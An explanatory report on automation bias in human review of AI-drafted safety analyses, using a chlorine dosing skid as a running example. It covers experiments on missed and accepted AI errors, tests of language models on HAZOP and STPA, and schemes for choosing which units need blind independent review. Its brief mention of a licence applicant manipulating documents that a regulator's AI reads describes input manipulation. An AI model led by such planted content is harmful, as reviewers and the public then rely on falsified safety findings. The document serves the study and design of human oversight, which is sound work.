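# Independent Verification and Unaided Review When AI Assists Safety Analysis

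## Why a human check on AI-assisted safety analysis can fail

Safety analysis is systematic work to find how a system could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm is, and what prevents it. Engineers do it before they build or change a chemical plant, an aircraft or a medical device, and regulators read the results before they grant a licence. Both groups now give parts of this work to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A person normally reads the output and signs for it, as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Experiments, most of them from cockpits and hospitals, suggest that people in this position miss errors they would have caught working alone.

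### One small system and five ways to analyse it

A chemical dosing skid is a system small enough to show how safety analysis works. It is a steel frame beside a drinking-water main, holding a tank of sodium hypochlorite (strong bleach) and a metering pump that injects the bleach into the main through a non-return valve. The pump must inject enough bleach to kill bacteria but not so much that it harms the people who drink the water. A controller sets the pump speed in proportion to the water flow, which is measured by a flow meter on the main. Downstream, an analyser measures chlorine and automatically stops the pump (called a trip) if the concentration gets too high.

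In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the drawing section by section, combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure, and writes down causes, consequences and existing protection for each combination. For example, "more flow" of bleach could be caused by a flow meter that reads high. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The pump diaphragm can split, or the analyser's sensor can foul and read low, and the analyst traces how each failure affects the whole system.

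In a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as an overdose, and works down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that would cause it, with probabilities where data exist. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines commands and covers cases in which no part has broken, such as a controller that keeps dosing based on an old flow reading after an operator has shut the main. A safety case is the argument, with its evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it usually draws on the other analyses.

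All of this work produces text, tables and diagrams, which a language model can draft. An engineer can paste in a description of the skid and ask for HAZOP rows, failure modes, a first fault tree or a list of unsafe commands. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites studies of ChatGPT-4 in STPA and of language models that attempt a HAZOP without human intervention. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) lists uses for reviewers, including summaries, checks of conformance with requirements, anomaly flags and preliminary technical judgements, but adds that large-scale use by nuclear regulators remains limited.

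### Omission and commission

Suppose a model drafts the skid's HAZOP and an engineer reads the draft before doing her own analysis. This approach, called AI-first review, makes automation bias more likely, which means relying on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake.

In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the AI did not flag it. For example, the draft might cover every way the pump can run too fast but have no row for the pump standing still. When a crew drains the main for maintenance, the pressure in it drops, and bleach can siphon through the idle pump. The trip cannot prevent this because the pump has already stopped, and the non-return valve cannot because the bleach is moving in the permitted direction. Every row in the draft is correct, so the engineer agrees with them all and signs without noticing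 that one is missing.

In a commission error, the reviewer accepts a wrong AI output despite available evidence against it. Suppose the model draws a fault tree in which an overdose requires both a controller fault and a failed trip. Using invented but plausible numbers, if the controller has a fault once in ten years and the trip fails one time in a hundred, the tree gives one overdose in a thousand years. But the wiring drawing on the engineer's desk shows that the trip signal runs through the same controller. If the fault that speeds up the pump also blocks the trip, the true rate is one overdose in ten years, a hundred times higher.

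### The simulated cockpit

The standard demonstration of both errors is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were a hundred such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated what to press. The aid gave no prompt for six events and contradicted the gauges or the map on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could err and that the other instruments were always right.

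Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 of the same events (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and only one of them followed none. Yet the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 over the whole session, against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the aid was usually right. Judged by that average alone, the aid would have seemed a success.

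The students thought the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. They relied on it despite underestimating it, so blind faith does not explain the result very well. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

The undergraduates' button-pressing task differs greatly from an engineer's review of a fault tree, but professional pilots did no better in a related simulation that Aviation Today (2000) describes. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire and the same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. The pilots could check with a glance at a gauge, whereas tracing the skid's trip signal through a set of drawings might take an hour. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the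 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, so the longer check probably makes a safety reviewer less likely to correct the AI's errors.

In a follow-up study with 144 students, Skitka tested whether telling people to check would help. Training that said they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did the word "Verify" on the display. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. Alberdi et al., writing about alerting systems in health care, give some reason to expect this. They argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss things, and that training and procedural changes do not address some of the causes.

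### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states on a task close to their own job. They read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Another six cases included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining each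 prediction by highlighting the parts of the X-ray it was based on.

| Model shown | Change from baseline, no explanation (95% interval) | Change from baseline, with heatmap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmap recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out that explanations help somewhat, but even the top of that range is less than the full loss. Some heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in old patients, and clinicians still followed the prediction.

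This result applies to the systems of its time. Jabbour and colleagues collected their data between April 2022 and January 2023, using models that could explain their output only by highlighting a region of an image. A language model gives its reasons in sentences, which a reader can check against what she knows. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, 20 cases and GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

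Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch its mistakes, but their evidence is weaker than their headline suggests. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The benefit to physicians was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which every format was equally right or equally wrong, though they point out that this also drops the cases where support mattered most. When diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step answer 30.4% of the time and the bare answer 30.6% of the time. They followed a ranked list of five possible diagnoses 80% of the time, so some formats clearly make physicians more likely to follow a wrong answer.

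Wrong AI advice can still make people less accurate, even with newer models and better-informed users. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore its advice. Those who received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Because every physician had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped.

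A later trial had some success with warnings. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw neither.

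It is less clear how strongly automation bias affects experts at their ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts on realistic tasks, which are more relevant to safety engineers, found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

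*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten experienced readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, a clear example of omission error. Sánchez treats the result as only a signal, because the study was small and its test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. The effect does seem to affect experts, but its size in safety review is unknown.

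### When the review takes months

The people in these experiments had seconds or minutes, but a safety reviewer may have months. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute in Washington, based his paper for the PSAM 18 conference in July 2026 on that difference. He writes about nuclear regulation, where an AI tool would help staff review a licence applicant's risk assessment.

Stein grants that slowness helps. Reviewers aren't under acute time pressure, several layers of review have a chance to catch each error, and having to justify a finding in writing makes people examine the evidence. The lack of time pressure may help less than it seems to. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, reports that some studies found more dependence on automation under time pressure and others found less. Stein also notes that the written justification offers no protection if the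 reviewer copies the AI's reasoning into it.

Slow review also has hazards. After months or years with a reliable tool, people start to assume that no problem exists if the tool hasn't flagged one. Submissions are too long to take in whole, so reviewers are strongly tempted to rely on the AI to check completeness. Staff who no longer do routine checks by hand may lose the fluency they need to judge the AI's work. Responsibility also becomes diffuse, because each reviewer assumes that another has looked. In Stein's example, a tool that is right 95% of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. On the skid, an engineer who has read fifty good AI drafts may not notice that the next one leaves out the siphon.

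Stein uses the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people, to show how an organisation's human checks come to fail. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system's target classification and traced that trust to training that had put too little weight on independent verification. The operators had almost no time, so the case is a poor match for safety analysis in that respect, but its lessons about training and culture apply better.

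He proposes five controls:

- Independent verification of safety-significant AI conclusions, by a qualified reviewer who forms an initial assessment before seeing the AI output.
- Explicit uncertainty and limits. The tool should present its assumptions and known weak spots alongside each conclusion, and flag results that sit close to a decision threshold.
- Traceability from every AI finding to the requirement, document or fact it rests on.
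- Periodic manual review exercises, in which staff do selected tasks without AI.
- Named responsibility for each judgement, together with monitoring of how reviewers behave: how often they accept or dispute AI findings, how deeply they verify, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch.

Stein tests none of these controls in safety review. He draws on evidence from medicine, aviation and defence, and says that direct evidence from AI-assisted regulatory review is limited because the practice is so new. The controls are reasonable proposals, but nobody has yet measured their effect in this setting.

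### The two safeguards

Independent verification and manual exercises protect different things, but they are easy to confuse because in both a person reviews the drawings without seeing any AI output.

The second review protects the current analysis by relying on a blind first assessment, in which a qualified person records their own analysis before seeing the AI's output. For the skid, an engineer lists the hazards she finds in the drawings, and only then opens the AI's HAZOP and compares the two. She may list the siphon even if the AI missed it, and she has to consider for herself where the trip signal goes.

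An unaided exercise is a scheduled analysis done without AI to maintain and measure analysts' skill. A team might work through the skid by hand once a year even though a good AI-assisted HAZOP is already on file. The exercise may not improve that HAZOP, but it is meant to preserve the team's ability to review one. This assumes that analysts lose skill when AI does the work, for which there is still little direct evidence. An engineer who has not run a HAZOP without AI in three years can still fill in the form for a blind first assessment, but her list may be short, which would make the AI's draft look complete by comparison.

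## What a checker has to find in an AI-written analysis

The difficulty of the human check depends on the kinds of errors language models make in safety analyses. Since 2023, researchers have tested models on several of the usual methods, mostly by giving a model a description of a system and asking experts to mark the result. Most of the models tested are now old, so their error rates are out of date. The kinds of errors they made are still useful to know because a reviewer can see only some of them by reading the analysis.

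### Tests of language models on safety analysis

One early test used a system about as simple as the dosing skid. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, described a water heater to ChatGPT (the version of 9 January 2023) and asked it STPA questions one at a time. Each question combined a command, a guide phrase and a dangerous event. One example was whether the controller could cause the outflowing water to exceed 90°C by switching the heater on too early. They asked 78 questions about three versions of the heater, each more complex than the last. Both authors had experience with STPA, and they marked every word of every answer as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

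*The Competence Shadow* reports that 64% of the answers in this test contained useful information. An answer only had to contain some correct and useful words to count, and 59% of the answers also contained something incorrect. By word count, about 35% of the text was correct and useful. The incorrect share rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% for the next and 36% for the most complex. Diemert and Weber call even the most complex version remarkably simple, so a real plant might have produced more errors.

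Other tests of language models on STPA gave similarly mixed results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that it may be too unreliable to use without human intervention. According to *The Competence Shadow*, Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced. (An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some situation, such as starting the dosing pump while the main is empty.) That figure counts small rewordings together with serious mistakes. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini work alone on STPA and on a method that examines how everyday variations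 in linked activities can combine to cause harm. They found weaknesses in both models' analyses, though ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant diagram and prompt. They compared the resulting HAZOP worksheets, which ran to dozens of pages, with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios they generated were valid. Gemini generated the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, of which only about 13 would be valid even at the 37% rate.

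Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, asked ChatGPT to identify failure modes, fill in FMEA tables and suggest ways to reduce risk for six consumer products. *The Competence Shadow* reports that they found it adequate at thinking up hazards but poor at risk assessment that depends on numbers. It also cites a benchmark by Dokas (2026) in which results varied significantly between categories of hazard. If that holds for newer models, a team that has found a model reliable on mechanical hazards, say, can't assume it is reliable on chemical ones.

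GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the ChatGPT that Diemert and Weber tested is older than GPT-4. Models have improved a lot since, and a current one may well produce far fewer invalid scenarios, but checking its output still takes time. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a workflow that generates about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. An engineer who spent five minutes on each row would need almost 17 hours to check them. Few real industrial HAZOPs are available to score such output against, so Liang and Sin compare workflows with each other and rely on expert opinion of the results.

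### Errors that a reviewer can find in a row

A wrong entry makes a false claim about the system, and a reviewer can catch it by checking it against a drawing and some physics. Diemert and Weber give an example of a correct conclusion supported by a wrong reason. They asked whether opening the heater's inflow valve too early could make the outflowing water too hot. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but added that the valve does not affect the outflowing water's temperature. It does, because the incoming water mixes with the water in the tank. A reviewer who agrees with the "no" may not read the explanation closely, and someone could later use that explanation to rule out the valve as a cause of a different hazard.

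An entry can also be the wrong kind of thing. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from a workshop at MIT, reproduces a session in which a user uploaded the STPA handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed items such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and a broken part is only one possible cause of such a state. The slides report that none of ChatGPT's hazards complied with the handbook. The same mistake on the skid would be to list "flow meter malfunction" instead of "too much chlorine in the drinking water". Each malfunction on such a list could be real, but an engineer who worked only from the list would miss the overdoses that happen when every part works as designed.

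Ratings of severity and likelihood are harder to check, because the right value depends on facts outside the row. *The Competence Shadow* gives the example of an unexpected arm movement by a robot, which is of low severity in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia. Similarly, "unlikely" may be a fair description of a siphon in a main that crews drain once in ten years, but not in one they drain every month. Diemert and Weber noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "unlikely" and "no" as synonyms, rather than using "unlikely" to estimate probability.

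A wrong rating can do damage even if the description next to it is accurate. Many FMEAs rank failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. If a model gives the skid's split pump diaphragm a 3 for frequency when the maintenance log supports a 6, the product is half what it should be. The failure drops down the list and may fall below the team's threshold for action.

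Generic entries are true of almost any system. Diemert and Weber often found advice that the controller should monitor the water temperature or that the system should have safety mechanisms. They classed such advice as correct but not useful, along with repetition and other padding, and this category made up about 38% of the text. In the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues, the protective measures the models proposed were heavily biased towards procedures, which are instructions for people to follow. "Train operators to monitor chlorine levels" is good advice for the skid, and few reviewers would delete it, but it makes the row look protected when the hazard may need a device that works whether or not anyone is watching. A checker can spot a generic entry by asking whether it would be just as true of another system, such as a boiler.

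An entry has a broken link to evidence when the document it cites does not support it, whether or not the entry is true. A safety case might claim that the trip stops the pump within five seconds and cite a real test report, but for an earlier version of the controller software. The reviewer can discover this only by opening the report. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that the output of a single prompt such as "list hazards" is often inconsistently structured and hard to trace.

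Published papers also contain citation errors. *The Competence Shadow* attributes the HAZOP results of Lee and colleagues to "Qi et al.", and its text attributes Dokas's benchmark to "Bharadwaj et al." The titles in its reference list are correct, so a reader can find the right studies by title, but searching by author name might lead to the paper by Qi and colleagues, which covers a different method and different systems.

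### Hazards that are not in the table

All of these errors leave something on the page to question. A missing hazard leaves nothing, as part of a HAZOP for the skid shows:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow of bleach | Pump stops | Water leaves without disinfection | Analyser shows low chlorine |
| More flow of bleach | Flow meter reads high | Overdose | Analyser trips the pump |
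| Reverse flow | Pressure in the main pushes water towards the tank | Water dilutes the bleach | Non-return valve |
| Less pressure in the main | Crew drains the main for maintenance | Customers lose supply | Crew gives notice; controller stops the pump at zero flow |

The table omits the siphon through the idle pump, which belongs in the last row as a second consequence of draining the main. When the crew refills the main, the first water to reach customers could carry a slug of strong bleach. An engineer can check every row against the drawings and find it correct, then check that the table covers the guide words and see no obvious gap. The last row makes the siphon harder to think of, because it correctly records that the controller stops the pump, and a stopped pump sounds safe.

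To find the siphon, the engineer has to ask where the bleach can go when the pump is off and the main is empty, and nothing in the table leads her to ask that. She can't answer without knowing whether the tank is higher than the main and how crews do maintenance, and the model may have had neither fact. A reviewer who reads the draft first may also search less widely than she would have on her own.

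An analysis can also miss hazards because of the prompt. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT which dangerous events to consider and added that there were no others. In preliminary runs without that last statement, ChatGPT suggested more, such as the water in the tank freezing. The restriction was a sensible way to keep the experiment manageable, but it means that the 64% figure doesn't measure how many hazards ChatGPT would have missed. Similarly, an engineer who limits a prompt to normal operation could lose the hazards that arise during maintenance. Her reviewer would need to see the prompt as well as the table to notice the omission.

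A checker has no complete list of right answers to compare with an analysis of a real laboratory or dosing skid. Researchers can make such a list for an artificial test. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* includes 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and concludes that the models tested remain far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. For real systems, *The Competence Shadow* argues that nobody can verify before a system enters service that an analysis has found every way the system could cause harm. Some failures become known only through accidents, often years after the design is fixed, and companies tend to keep their incident records private because of liability and intellectual property.

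Without an answer key, studies usually rely on experts. Lee and colleagues used an expert worksheet. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared safety documents written by language models with those of experienced engineers. *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a study of a portable water production system, used expert review to judge the coverage and accuracy of the output. Such comparisons can reveal hazards that the experts know and the model missed, but not hazards that both missed. A model could match an expert worksheet perfectly and still leave out the siphon.

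Experts also disagree for good reasons. *The Competence Shadow* predicts that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for one system, because they would divide it up differently and choose different levels of detail. So when an AI-written table lacks a row that an expert's table has, the reviewer must work out whether the hazard is missing or appears elsewhere under another name. Statistical methods can estimate how many hazards remain unfound, but they don't identify them.

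This is also a problem for rules about software tools. *The Competence Shadow* points out that existing methods of approving tools for safety work classify each output as correct or incorrect, then assess whether people can catch the incorrect ones. Under those definitions, a plausible but incomplete list of hazards, such as the table above, does not count as a malfunction.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

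The tests above measure what models produce, but not whether people catch the errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this for software. In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

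People readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the silent defect unresolved, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. These ratings would have given a manager little help in deciding which work to review again.

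The participants weren't idle. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but much of that activity could not have exposed the defect. One task asked for code to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

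| How the attempt ended | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks and missed the defect | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In most of the failures, people never had the decisive evidence in front of them. Those who succeeded took longer, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and spent a larger share of that time not typing. After allowing for time, the amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure. Monitoring reviewers by counting their clicks or comments could therefore reward busy people over those who stop to think.

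Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not related to success in this way. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice could explain part of this gain. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. The feedback did not make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

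A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

The 39% is not a reliable estimate for safety engineers. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and one participant said the work felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Resolution rates also varied widely by defect, from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. A HAZOP reviewer usually has more time, more at stake, and colleagues who will read the same pages.

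It is more plausible that the pattern carries over and that generic checks leave reviewers confident without exposing the defect. The programmers had an easier job in one respect, because their task brief listed every requirement, including the refunds, and they could run the code to see what it did. The engineer reviewing the skid has no list that includes the siphon, and she can't run a HAZOP table to see whether it fails.

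## Deciding which analyses need an independent second review

A blind first assessment takes about as long as doing the analysis without AI. A team that did one for every part of every analysis would lose most of the time the AI had saved, so it has to choose the parts where a blind assessment matters most. Two proposals from 2026, one from structural engineering and one from software security, offer ways to choose. Neither proposal includes a test on a hazard analysis.

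### Splitting the work

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides engineering work into units small enough for one kind of check to suit the whole unit. Some units suit a deterministic check, which is a computation that applies a fixed rule and always gives the same answer for the same input. Tan sorts the units into five types:

| Type | Who does the work | Condition for using the result |
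|---|---|---|
| A | AI | A deterministic check accepts it |
| B | AI | A statistical test, calibrated on many earlier examples, accepts it |
| C | AI drafts or advises | A named, authorised person accepts the draft or makes the decision |
| D | Established software without AI | The software stays within the range of uses for which engineers validated it |
| E | Usually people, without AI | A record shows that AI contributed nothing |

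Type B will rarely suit safety analysis, because it needs a large stock of similar items with known right answers. Tan calculates that it takes 299 accepted examples without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Few companies have hundreds of comparable hazard analyses, and no hazard analysis has a complete set of known right answers.

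Tan tried the scheme on a stress analysis of an aluminium wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, and split the work into 17 units. In the only type A unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program to draw the spar, and the drawing had to pass 23 geometric checks. Six units used established software without AI. The other ten needed human judgement, such as deciding whether the computer model suited the question.

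The AI's drawing passed at the first attempt, but the stress results show more about the limits of deterministic checks. Tan had decided in advance to count a stress figure only if it changed by no more than 5% when the computer model divided the spar into smaller pieces. The rule excluded the clamped end, where Tan expected a misleading peak. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the load pulls on the spar, and it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals in the finer model. An engineer might have accepted that figure because it is only about half the allowable 469. But it had changed by more than 5%, so the software did not pass it and the question went to a person.

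The check worked correctly, but the approved rule did not account for the peak at the loaded end. Tan calls this the gap between a requirement and its formal version. Closing the gap depends on engineering judgement, because a program can only test the formal version.

Tan also derives when an AI with a deterministic check does better than the process it replaces. If the check applies its rule perfectly, the change in the share of correct results is:

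p × (q − g)

Here p is the share of AI outputs that the check accepts, q is the old process's error rate on those same items, and g is the share of accepted outputs that satisfy the rule but not the real requirement. With invented figures of 80% for p, 5% for q and 2% for g, the share of correct results rises by 2.4 percentage points. If g is 8% instead, it falls by 2.4 points.

The formula assumes that rejected items go to a process as good as the old one, and that the work recurs often enough for the rates to be meaningful. Tan does not apply it to one-off decisions such as the wing spar. The formula still shows why checking the format of a HAZOP worksheet gives little assurance about its hazards, because g could be large.

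### Choosing a kind of review

A safety team could adapt Tan's approach into a procedure with four steps:

1. Divide the analysis into units, by section of the plant and by task, and confirm that together they cover the whole system.
2. Rate how much harm an undetected error in each unit could cause.
3. Find out whether a deterministic check exists for the unit, and what it would leave unchecked.
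4. Assign a deterministic check, an ordinary review of the AI's draft or a blind first assessment.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives five criteria that help with these decisions. They come from software security, where the question is how far an AI may act without a person's approval:

- **Consequence** is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong. For the dosing skid, that could mean a town drinking over-chlorinated water.
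- **Reversibility** is whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion. An engineer can correct a HAZOP row in minutes while the skid is still a drawing, but nobody can recall water that people have drunk.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. Safety analysis usually allows days or weeks, so urgency is seldom a good reason to skip the review.
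- **Verifiability** is whether a check exists that is independent of the AI. Ghanem prefers deterministic checks, and would count a second AI only after measuring whether it misses the same errors.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether somebody could manipulate what the AI reads. This is probably a small risk for a water company analysing its own skid. It could be larger for a regulator whose AI reads documents written by a company that wants a licence.

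Under Ghanem's rules, an AI may act alone only if an error would do little harm, people could undo it quickly, a good independent check exists, and the inputs are hard to manipulate. If the harm could be severe or irreversible and there is time for an informed review, a person must approve each action after forming a view without seeing the AI's recommendation. If the consequences of an error are serious and no good independent check exists, the AI may only advise.

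Ghanem lets each organisation decide what counts as "high", so two companies could apply the same rules and review very different amounts. Ghanem also warns that physical systems would need separate treatment, because people often can't undo the harm. A water supply is one such system, which suggests that its review rules should be stricter than those for software.

For the skid, the result might look like this:

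| Unit | Possible result of a missed error | Deterministic check | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | No protection against the siphon | None for completeness | Blind first assessment |
| Structure of the overdose fault tree | Overdose rate a hundred times too low | None for whether the gates match the plant | Blind first assessment |
| Arithmetic in the fault tree | Wrong overdose rate | Recalculation by established software | Deterministic check |
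| References to test reports | A claim without support | Software can confirm that the right version exists, but not what it proves | Ordinary review, opening the reports |
| Layout of the worksheet | Small delay | Comparison with a template | Deterministic check |

The fault tree takes up two rows so that its structure and its calculation are assessed separately. Software can multiply the probabilities correctly but cannot detect that the trip signal runs through the faulty controller. If the team treated the tree as one unit, a correct calculation could lead them to trust the wrong structure.

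Tan's classification would put both the hazards and the tree's structure in type C, where a named person has to decide. But type C guarantees only that an authorised person accepted the result, and Tan states that this doesn't make the result correct. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's work is optional in Tan's scheme. Ghanem and Stein give a reason to make it compulsory for the units where a mistake would do the most harm.

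### The cost of reviewing everything

Suppose a HAZOP divides a water treatment works into 20 sections, called nodes, and an analyst needs 12 hours to work through each one without AI. (Both figures are invented.) The team judges that five nodes could cause serious harm, and it also picks one of the other 15 at random.

| Plan | Nodes assessed blind | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every node | 20 | 240 |
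| Five high-consequence nodes | 5 | 60 |
| Five high-consequence nodes and one random node | 6 | 72 |

The last plan saves 168 hours compared with assessing everything. The saving would be larger if these figures included the time to compare each assessment with the AI's draft.

Few teams have 240 hours available, so reviewing everything may in practice mean dividing fewer hours among all the nodes. If the team divided 72 hours equally among 20 nodes, each would get 3.6 hours, less than a third of what the analysis takes. An analyst with so little time would probably read the AI's draft and look for faults in it, and that kind of review misses the siphon.

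For this reason, Stein recommends blind review only for conclusions that directly affect the decision on a safety case, and wants the effort spent on a review to be proportionate to the consequence of an undetected error. Tan objects to uniform review because requiring a person to look at everything doesn't by itself create a record of who checked what, and against which requirement.

Ghanem also predicts that when there are many items to approve, people may catch more errors by auditing a sample properly than by approving every item. The prediction follows from research on people who monitor reliable automation, but Ghanem reports no experiment that tests it. It would be wrong if reviewers continued to catch the same share of errors as the number of items rose. A HAZOP team may also differ from a security team facing thousands of alerts, so the time budget is the stronger argument for selective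 review.

Reviewing the random node does little to protect this particular HAZOP. If the AI missed a serious hazard in one of the 15 lower-rated nodes, the draw has a one in 15 chance of picking that node. To raise the chance above half, the team would have to draw eight of the 15, bringing the total to 13 nodes and 156 hours.

The draw is more useful as a test of the sorting. If the analyst finds a serious hazard in a node the team rated as harmless, the team has reason to rate the other 14 again. A company that repeats the draw on every project will gradually learn how often its ratings are wrong. The team should draw the node after finishing the AI-assisted draft, so nobody takes extra care over it.

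Sorting is worthwhile only for a large analysis. The skid alone might have three nodes, which would take 36 hours at the same rate. With a town's drinking water at stake, assessing all three blind would be simpler.

### Severity ratings and missing rows

Using the severity ratings in an AI-written HAZOP to choose the five nodes would be a mistake, even if it saved time, because the ratings depend on the hazards the AI found.

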